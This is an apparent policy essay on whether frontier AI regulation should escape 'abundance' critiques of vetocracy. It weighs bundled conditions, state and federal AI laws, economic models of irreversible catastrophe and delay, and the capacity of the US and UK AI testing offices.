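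One of those rules favours contractors with annual revenue below $7 million. Few of these small contractors are available, so the same ones work on many projects and delay them. The developers estimated that requirements like this could add six to nine months and millions of dollars. The city's arts commission also reviews the design, and the mayor's disability office checks the building, which must already comply with federal disability law. If the office's inspectors decide at the end that every door threshold is two centimetres off, tenants wait another couple of months, and the developers may miss a financing deadline, which can cost another $2 million.

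Klein's other example is the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion to subsidize American semiconductor factories. An industry group estimated that a factory in the United States costs about 30 percent more to build and run over ten years than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Yet when the Commerce Department invited applications in February 2023, it asked companies about child care, climate, women in construction, small and minority-owned suppliers, and investment in local transit and schools. He liked many of these goals but saw little effort to reduce costs.

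Each added goal has supporters, who ask for a condition to protect it. The applicant then has to prove it meets the condition, and an official has to check. Anyone who later proposes dropping the condition has to fight its supporters, so officials add conditions far more often than they remove them. Klein doubts that any single condition is decisive, since a company that can build a chip factory can also arrange child care, but he worries about their combined effect.

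Some conditions help a project. The Schwabs required that Tahanan take less than three years to build and cost less than $400,000 a flat, and both conditions served the purpose of housing people quickly and cheaply.

Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, told Klein that the items on her department's list were "nudges" that made the factories more likely to succeed. A new factory would need 7,000 to 9,000 workers, and almost nobody in the building trades was unemployed, so companies would have to recruit women, who might need child care. That is a good defence of the child care plan, but it doesn't explain the interest in local transit. Raimondo also said that only Congress could speed up permits and visas, and in October 2024 Congress did exempt many of the subsidized factories from federal environmental review. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona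 factory soon afterwards. So the conditions didn't make the programme fail, but the factory's success doesn't show how much they added to its cost.

### Several aims or several conditions

The bagel image conflates two situations. A law may pursue several aims through separate programmes, or it may make a single approval depend on several conditions, and only the second approach adds vetoes.

Suppose Congress wants to know how AI affects employment as well as whether new models are dangerous. It could require developers to send the Labor Department a jobs report every quarter, and fine those that are late. Or it could forbid the release of a model until the Labor Department had accepted a jobs plan for it. Both laws would have the same aim and require most of the same paperwork, but only the second would let delays at the Labor Department keep a safe model off the market. Each additional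 office whose consent the law required would add to that risk, just as each required approval makes a railway more likely to be delayed.

San Francisco's housing rules are joint conditions, because a single building has to satisfy all of them before anyone moves in.

Each aim in a bill also brings opponents who may defeat all of it, and an agency responsible for all the aims may pursue none of them well. But if one of the law's programmes falls behind, the others can usually continue.

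A law with only one aim can also contain several vetoes. The SAFE AI Act is almost entirely about safety, yet a new model might have to pass federal tests, meet federal standards and stay within a limit on the growth of its capabilities. Removing the provisions on jobs and children from an AI bill could therefore still leave three separate grounds for refusing a developer.

### What the AI laws combine

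President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had eight broad aims: safety, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international cooperation. It gave federal agencies about 150 tasks but required little of frontier developers. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests, but it didn't need permission to release the model. The agencies could work on most of their tasks separately. In July 2024 the White House reported that they had finished every task due in the first 270 days on schedule.

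The breadth of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI may have hurt it politically. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which ended the safety reporting along with the parts his party disliked most. An order limited to safety would have given opponents less to object to. But it might not have survived either, since the complaint about innovation would still have applied and a president can revoke any executive order with a signature.

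Colorado's AI Act of 2024, whose reporting duties Frazier criticized, had a single aim, to prevent discrimination. It covered decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies that used AI systems for these decisions would have had to manage the risk of discrimination, assess each system's effects and notify the people affected. No official had to approve a system before a company used it.

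The law still ran into trouble. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", and legislators failed to amend it in 2025. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes as the result of several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and people worried about the cost to business. The new law will take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

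The replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, as Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Klein's column would suggest removing side goals to protect the main one, but Colorado's legislators removed the central duty and kept a lighter version of the paperwork. The change is smaller than it sounds because other civil rights laws still forbid discrimination, but the episode gives little support to the idea that a law with one aim is safe from its opponents.

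California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three co-sponsors, presented the bill chiefly as a plan for the cluster in its press release *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024). The other co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee also noted support from labour organizations. The cluster gave people who cared about economic access a reason to campaign for a bill about catastrophes, and developers would not have had to wait for the state to build it before releasing their models.

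The cluster also can't explain the veto, because Governor Newsom signed SB 53 the next year with CalCompute in it. The cluster was in SB 53 before most of the safety duties were. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves an early version that dealt mainly with CalCompute and whistleblowers, and the requirement for safety frameworks was added later.

SB 53, usually cited as a narrow law, isn't purely a safety law, because it also provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. An analysis by the California Legislature says the state will set up the consortium only if legislators provide the money. The safety duties apply even if they never do. The law is still narrow in the way that matters most to developers, because they can release a model without satisfying anyone about the cluster.

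Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much broader federal draft in March 2026. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is 291 pages long and covers innovation, children, liability, intellectual property and online content, according to Fox Rothschild (2026). Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* also lists a duty of care towards users and quarterly reports on AI-related layoffs. Under an earlier outline from her office, the bill would also require protocols for catastrophic risk and override state laws on that subject. The National Law Review found the draft strikingly dense for a bill meant to deliver the light national standard that Trump had promised.

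The quarterly job reports wouldn't delay a model, because they are due regardless of what a developer releases. The bundle's more obvious problem is getting through Congress. Covering many subjects has won it support from advocates for children, artists and musicians, but each subject also gives someone a reason to vote against it. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told The Daily Signal that two of its child-safety measures might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest.

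In June, the White House offered to support the same popular causes (children's online safety, protection against digital imitations of performers, and age checks) if Congress would block state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free-speech groups objected to the deal, though they might have had little to say about a bill confined to testing frontier models.

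### The price of a coalition

Legislators usually add goals because they need votes. From the New World attributes the complexity of large Democratic bills to the party's coalition, in which many interest groups have to get something. A drafter who removes these groups' conditions may end up with a simpler bill that doesn't pass.

In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (2026), the LessWrong user themayadecline, who ran Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York, urges AI safety advocates to think more like the populist left. She argues that AI companies will resist any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction, because it will also reduce their profits, and that they will resist laws about AI that denies people health benefits, replaces workers or teaches in schools. Safety advocates and the groups that want those other laws therefore have the same opponents.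 She expects the struggle to last for decades after the first safety law passes, which makes lasting allies more valuable than a single deal.

She now advises Guardrails Alliance, a political group funded by AI workers and by teachers' and professors' unions, among others. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that all five candidates the group opposed in November's general election lost, but warns against reading much into this, because most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

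Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise doubts that a movement can attract crowds by demanding that chief executives pause if all their competitors do. *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026) argues that if safety advocates really fear extinction, they should accept sacrifices in their other policy preferences, as a cancer patient accepts the side effects of chemotherapy. This is a good reason to tolerate an ally's unrelated programme if the safety law can't pass without it, but a weaker reason to let that programme delay safety work, since patients accept the side effects because chemotherapy treats the cancer.

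Allies can also block a compromise. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, describes how this happened to a draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June. It would have put the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and funded CAISI, the federal testing office, in exchange for overriding many state laws, which is known as preemption. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, he says, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and ignored the draft's effect on safety. He traces this to the broad alliance that had defeated the 2025 moratorium on state laws, since most of its members, including unions and child-safety groups, would never accept preemption in exchange for a narrow safety law.

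Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that, besides the objections to preemption, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Leicht also admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. The alliance was betting on a better offer, and so far it has been right, because Trahan's revised bill and its two main rivals all leave stronger state laws in place, though none of the three has passed. If a serious accident happens while the allies are still waiting for a better law, the June draft may look much better in hindsight.

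Leicht would prefer separate organizations, each making the case for safety to a different group of voters, so that people who disagree about jobs or copyright can still agree on frontier rules. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and some of them will have to come from Republicans who don't want to help a teachers' union. A narrow bill gives them less to object to. It is also easier to administer, because an office that only tests whether models can help with weapons can hire weapons specialists, and Congress can tell fairly easily whether the office is doing its job. The weakness of a narrow bill is that few voters will notice if a later Congress repeals it.

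The allies can pursue their goals in separate bills. In autumn 2025 California enacted SB 53 and, two weeks later, a separate law on companion chatbots that pleased children's advocates. If a court strikes down the chatbot law, SB 53 will be unaffected. Congress passes far fewer laws than California does, so federal sponsors have more reason to combine subjects. They could still give each subject its own title and its own officials, state that the rest of the act survives if a court strikes down one part, and punish a late jobs report with a fine rather than a delay to the model's release.

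## Does the risk of irreversible catastrophe justify an exception?

Many people who want fewer vetoes on building make an exception for frontier AI because its harms could be irreversible. A city that wrongly delays an apartment building can still approve it next year, but if a government lets a company release a model and someone then uses the model to spread an engineered virus, reversing the decision won't undo the harm. Societies usually learn to manage a technology by using it and correcting what goes wrong, and that method fails if the first serious mistake is too large to recover from.

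Scott Alexander uses the mathematics of betting to defend the exception. Economists have studied the more general question of how much it is worth giving up to postpone an irreversible decision. Their answer depends on what people learn while they wait.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between preserving a wilderness and developing it. Suppose a government can have either a dam worth $100 million or the valley the dam would flood. The valley is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $160 million. Its expected value is $90 million, so a simple comparison favours the dam.

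Suppose a survey would reveal the valley's value within a year, and a dam built a year late would be worth only $90 million. A government that waits will keep the valley if it is worth $160 million and build the dam if it isn't. On average it ends up with $125 million, which is $25 million more than it gets by building at once. But if nobody carries out the survey, waiting just loses $10 million.

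"Quasi-option value" is economists' term for the value of what a government learns by putting off an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Claude Henry. It applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the government has a chance to learn more. The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A company that builds an expensive compliance department for a pointless rule won't get the money back, so quasi-option value can also be a reason to delay a regulation.

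Cass Sunstein applied this reasoning to law in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which proposes two principles narrower than the strong form of precaution he had rejected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case. He defends it partly by arguing that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and partly by distinguishing risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't.

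Sunstein's first principle supports a stricter review for published weights than for a service, because a developer can switch off a service but nobody can take back published weights. Switching off the service still won't recall a virus that someone has already made with its help.

### A price for delay

Suppose officials review each new model before its release. The review is worth the delay if

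*p* × *d* × *L* > *b* × *t*,

where *p* is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe, *d* is the chance that the review would prevent it, *L* is the loss, *b* is the benefit the public forgoes in each month of delay, and *t* is the number of months.

Suppose a safe model is worth $300 million a month to the public, so a three-month review costs $900 million. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and that one model in a thousand would cause one if nobody checked. These numbers are invented to show which quantities matter.

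| Situation | *d* | *t* | Expected loss prevented | Cost of delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tests | 0.5 | 3 | $5 billion | $0.9 billion | Yes |
| Weak tests | 0.1 | 3 | $1 billion | $0.9 billion | Barely |
| Weak tests, and half the time a foreign rival causes the catastrophe anyway | 0.05 | 3 | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | No |
| The same, with a shorter review | 0.05 | 1 | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | Yes |

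In their case against strict precaution, Winter and Bullock argue that restricting research in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their own. That is a good reason to lower *d*, but not to set it at zero. If a foreign rival is six months behind, an American review that finds a dangerous ability gives hospitals, software companies and governments six months to prepare for it.

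A shorter review is the simplest remedy when *d* is small, because halving the delay halves the losses it causes. But it helps only if most of the three months was time spent in a queue, because officials who skip half the tests to save time will also lower *d*.

The result is even more sensitive to *L*. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. At that value, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Even the weak three-month review in the third row would be worthwhile if one model in 190,000 would otherwise kill everyone.

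But anyone who counts lives in *L* has to count them in *b* too. If AI would save 100,000 American lives a year, and a three-month review delayed all of those benefits by three months, 25,000 more people would die, a loss valued at $250 billion. No review in the table would then be worthwhile against a $10 trillion catastrophe. Against extinction, with *p* still at one in a thousand, the review would be worthwhile with a *d* of 0.1 but not with a *d* of 0.05. The $250 billion figure is probably far too high, because delaying one model by three months is unlikely to delay every cure by as much. Still, a critic of drug delay can fairly insist on counting the lives lost to delay.

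The formula also leaves out safe models that officials wrongly refuse, and such refusals would add to the drawbacks of any review that can block a model.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

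How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which Jones represents by *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. In that case they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that he found this surprising. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should never start, because the growth rate divided by the risk is 5, which is already below 6.

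If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American is now at 6 and the ceiling is 7. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

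| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, and people live twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, and people live twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones gets 7.1 percent by comparing unlimited wealth with ordinary growth. Unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, which would justify up to a one-in-seven chance of death if the alternative were no growth. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, once Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

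Longer lives change the answer far more than wealth does, because the model caps the value of extra wealth but not of extra years. When Jones discounts the future less, he finds that people should accept a risk above 90 percent for a doubled lifespan, even with a *γ* of 3. Without longer lives, lower discounting makes them more cautious. So someone who cares strongly about future generations could use this model to argue for stopping AI or for developing it quickly, depending on how much they expect it to lengthen lives.

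These cutoffs apply to the choice of whether to use AI at all, so a high cutoff doesn't mean that caution is worthless. Jones's formulas also imply that, with a *γ* of 2 and 10 percent growth, waiting one year lowers expected welfare by about 0.2 percent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, say from 3 percent to 2.8. If AI would also double lifespans, the wait has to cut the risk by about 0.6 points. A society that would rationally accept a 29 percent risk if it had no alternative should still wait a year if doing so would lower the risk to 28 percent.

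An online extension of Jones's paper *‘The AI Dilemma’* lets society pause before it decides. After an error in the extension's code was corrected in August 2025, the reported results showed that some pause was optimal in certain cases. Jones says that his paper omits delay and investment in safety, among other things, and that its yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are completely made up.

Jones took up safety spending in the 2025 paper. A person whose life is valued at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. That is more than average American output per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI over ten years, half of it avoidable, and concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent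 of its output each year on reducing that risk. The calculation includes only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

But the best amount would fall to zero if safety spending were only a fifth as effective as he assumes. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was low and the remedies were poor. A weak *d* undermines a review in the same way, however frightening the catastrophe is.

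### How fast should a society adopt AI?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one, which grows faster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, so sectors should switch gradually, starting with those where the harm would be smallest.

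In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the danger takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that had adopted the technology by then would be unable to switch back. After 20 years with no sign of danger, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

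Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth can lead to more harm. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects it. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be small relative to output.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time and leaves the others unrestricted. This supports limits on using AI in places like power grids more directly than it supports a licence for every new model. The case for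 a licence is stronger when release itself creates the danger, for example if anyone with an account could get help with a weapon.

The case for slow adoption depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society discovers the danger over time, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the alternative, in which society discovers harms only through use.

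Suppose an AI system brings benefits of $1 billion a year but has a 40 percent chance of doing $3 billion of damage a year. The expected loss from using it for one year is $200 million. But if that year reveals whether the system is harmful, people can drop a harmful one and keep a safe one. The 60 percent chance of a $1 billion gain in the second year is worth $600 million, which makes the expected total a gain of $400 million, so they should adopt it at once. If they can't drop it, they also face a 40 percent chance of losing $2 billion in the second year, and the expected total becomes a loss of $400 million.

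Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Laboratory tests could not have shown how millions of teenagers would treat a chatbot as a friend. If the chatbot harms them, the company can change it, although some of the harm will be permanent. Testers can find out before release whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and it would be reckless to wait and learn this from users. The exception for irreversible harm therefore applies much more clearly to models that might help someone make a pathogen than to chatbots that teenagers befriend.

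### Every loss is irreversible

Opponents of building have also argued from irreversibility for half a century. NEPA, the environmental review law of 1970, requires a full impact statement to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" a project would involve. A drained wetland may never recover, and nobody can rebuild an old neighbourhood exactly as it was. If irreversibility alone justified a veto, it would justify most of the vetoes abundance writers want to remove.

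The word "irreversible" excludes very little. Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards, and this includes losses from delay. A family that spends three years in a crowded flat while a city reviews a new building doesn't get those years back, and some of the carbon dioxide from a coal plant that keeps running while a wind farm waits for approval will stay in the air for centuries.

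Such a claim can be right that a harm is irreversible but wrong about how likely it is, as it was when opponents of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee warned that it would drive the snail darter, a small fish, to extinction. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam because it would have destroyed the species' only known habitat. Congress exempted the dam the next year. Biologists later found the fish in other rivers, and in 2025 researchers at Yale concluded that it wasn't a separate species.

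Such cases differ from frontier AI most clearly in the size of the possible loss. Suppose a building of 100 flats would be worth $100,000 a month to its tenants, beyond what they pay. A two-year review would cost them $2.4 million. If the building has a 10 percent chance of destroying a grove worth $5 million, and the review has an even chance of preventing that loss, the review is worth $250,000, about a tenth of its cost. Even if the grove were worth three times as much, the review would cost more than it was worth. The loss from an engineered pandemic would be millions of times larger than the loss of the grove.

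Environmentalists more often have evidence for the danger they warn about than advocates of AI regulation do. People have seen thousands of wetlands disappear and can estimate the damage from losing the next one. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the probability *p* of the enormous loss *L* is very uncertain.

Delays also differ in how much officials learn from them. A biologist may need one spring to count the birds in a wetland, but a second year in court adds nothing to the count. Option value gives officials a reason to hold a model back only while they are learning something about it. If a model waits ten weeks in a queue while officials are busy with another one, and is then tested for two weeks, the argument from irreversible harm supports only the two weeks of testing.

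### How strong is the evidence?

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubts that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026), he cites Alexander's estimates of the chance that it will, which range from one in five to one in three. Other people's estimates vary just as widely. Jones reports a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. These numbers record what informed people believe and, unlike a count of failed aircraft parts, don't measure how often anything happens.

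In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker's argument that alarming scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that ends in omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he needs no such theory, because each generation of models is more capable than the last and at some point one will surpass people. He adds that abilities rise together, so the models that translate best also tend to write and forecast best. He lists occasions since 2019 on which Pinker doubted that models would improve much, and points out that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

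Alexander is right about the trend, but a capable model won't necessarily try to kill people, and Pinker's point about experiments still partly holds. Someone who designs a virus with a model's help has to grow and test it, which takes time and may attract attention. The point is much weaker for cyberattacks, because a model can run thousands of experiments on computers in an hour. So Pinker's point is a reason to lower *p* for some catastrophes but not for others.

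In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives three reasons why people who fear superhuman AI rarely offer the detailed evidence that sceptics ask for. Any path to extinction that a person can describe today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing enough warning would lead people to prevent the disaster. And it would be irresponsible to publish a workable plan for killing everyone. Nielsen notes that the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, by contrast, could say which materials would undergo fission and why.

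His explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't raise *p*, because someone with a groundless fear could give the same one. It does suggest concentrating on dangers that testers can examine privately. Nielsen's main concern is "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Officials can check whether a model supplies part of such a recipe without publishing the recipe or settling what a superintelligence would want.

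Another objection is that tiny probabilities of huge losses can't help us choose a rule, because if *L* is large enough, almost any *p* will justify almost any rule, and one can usually invent an equally tiny probability on the other side. Winter and Bullock make a version of this argument. They accept that an "infinite" loss would in theory outweigh any finite benefit, but doubt that AI's risks are more infinite than its benefits, since a powerful system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

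Regulators can use very small probabilities when they have data to estimate them. Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can enforce this because engineers know how often the parts fail. Nobody has such figures for AI, so an official who put *p* at one in a billion would be guessing. It makes more sense to work out how large *p* must be for a rule to be worthwhile, and then ask whether that is believable. The three-month review with weak tests is worthwhile only if *p* is at least about one in 1,100, a number people can sensibly debate. Legislators should ignore any calculation that justifies a rule only by multiplying a one-in-a-trillion chance by the value of all future generations.

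The amount of evidence needed also depends on what it is supposed to justify. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticizes a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. It argues that good regulation has to deal with both present and future risks. As the title suggests, a very large possible catastrophe should be taken seriously on less evidence than a smaller one. But investigating a danger takes less evidence to justify than banning whatever might cause it, so a two-week test needs much less evidence than a five-year pause.

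### Defences instead of delay

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk and that governments should make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of AI policy. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, hospitals can keep backups that attackers can't reach, and governments can prepare to produce vaccines quickly.

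An abundance writer can easily support this approach, because it mostly involves building things and nobody has to wait for a permit. It also works where review is weakest. American officials can't test a model that a foreign rival releases without warning, but screening DNA orders can stop a buyer whichever model the instructions came from. In the formula, better defences reduce *p* or *L*, so they also weaken the case for holding models back.

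However, defences take years to build, while a new model may arrive in months. Some attacks may also be too hard to defend against. Nielsen calls these "dominant" recipes for ruin, and thinks the only protection might be to prevent their discovery. A government that relies on resilience still needs to know which attacks are becoming easier, and testing new models is one of the best ways to find out.

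Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and haven't tried to estimate probabilities. They may be right about the median and still not have answered the argument for an exception. A homeowner buys fire insurance although the median house never burns down. Their warning about the harm drastic measures can do counts heavily against a ban, but a brief test would do little harm if the future is as ordinary as they expect.

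### Powers in reserve

Winter and Bullock apply the idea of an option to government, in an approach they call "radical optionality". A government would put off most restrictions on AI but still collect reports from developers, protect employees who reveal dangers, test models, secure model weights against theft and hire experts well before it needed them. They think governments should spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being wasted, the 5 percent chance of it proving useful would justify the cost a thousand times over.

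That sounds like the reasoning about huge stakes that they distrust in the precautionary principle. The difference is in who bears the loss. An unnecessary testing office would waste taxpayers' money, but it wouldn't make anyone wait for a useful model. By their account, the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

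Winter and Bullock also warn against writing today's guesses into law, as SB 1047 would have done with its $100 million cost threshold. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, and would use rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

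One objection is that officials who have the means to intervene will look for reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock answer that gathering information and hiring staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the rest. They leave new emergency powers out of their proposal because a president could use them against political enemies or a disobedient company. This weakens the option, since a government that can recognize a dangerous model also needs a lawful way to stop it. Without one, it may use a law written for another purpose, as the Trump administration did with export controls in June.

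Vetocracy makes it riskier to wait for a warning before regulating. If Congress has to pass a new law after the warning arrives, anyone who can block legislation can keep the government from acting in time. A conditional rule avoids this because Congress passes it in advance. It could, for instance, require developers to hold back any model that substantially helps an untrained person make a pathogen until they have shown that their safeguards work. Other models would be released as usual. Someone would still have to test the models, and do it quickly enough that harmless ones weren't delayed too.

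## Could government review frontier models quickly and well?

Abundance writers usually want to fix slow government with fewer steps, better staff, an official with clear authority and a deadline for the decision, rather than have government do less. For frontier AI, that would mean an office that can test a model in weeks and then approve or block its release. The United States and Britain already have offices that test unreleased models, but neither office can block a release.

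### Why government struggles with technology

Jennifer Pahlka was a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, and abundance writers often rely on her account of why government computer systems fail. In an essay republished by the Niskanen Center, she defines state capacity as "simply the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". She blames its decline for problems as different as the botched response to Covid and the failure to build green infrastructure.

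Jennifer Pahlka's *Recoding America* (2023) describes how a reasonable law becomes more rigid as it passes down through a bureaucracy, without anyone vetoing anything. A 1996 act told agencies to plan their computer systems coherently. Officials turned that into guidance, and other officials turned the guidance into requirements. Years later, engineers working on ground software for GPS satellites had to include a component that slowed the system down, although the act never mentioned it.

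Pahlka also tells the story of Jack Cable, a teenager who won a Pentagon hacking contest and then applied to work for the Pentagon's digital team. Personnel staff with no technical training judged him unqualified and suggested he first spend a year selling computers. An AI testing office that hired this way would select people for their skill at job applications rather than their technical ability. The usual remedy is to have working specialists assess the candidates. Federal agencies have started to do this, but it takes up the specialists' time.

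Jen Pahlka says in her ChinaTalk interview that nearly every dysfunctional policy has a constituency that benefits from it. Likewise, a weak testing office would benefit any developer that prefers not to be tested.

Pahlka's remarks on AI are mostly about how government should use it. Pahlka (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, told senators that if AI improves public services, the main reason won't be how much or how little anyone constrains it. The same reasoning applies fairly well to frontier safety. Congress could write an excellent testing standard that achieved nothing because the testing office had nobody who could break a model's safeguards, or because officials turned one sentence of the act into a 400-page form.

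### The American and British offices

The American office is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so NIST now officially calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also began in November 2023, but the two governments have treated their offices very differently since.

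| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $15 million this year | £66 million a year, or about $88 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Power over developers | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Time for tests | Up to 30 days under the June order, if the developer takes part | Whatever the developer agrees to |

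The British budget and technical staff figures come from UK AISI itself, and the American ones come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI has a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and half of that loan makes up a third of its money this year.

CAISI has some excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would also let CAISI evaluate models before release. But the Commerce Department later removed the details of those agreements from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, Transformer reports. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research wherever possible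 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the British institute seems to be giving developers more help to fix their models before release.

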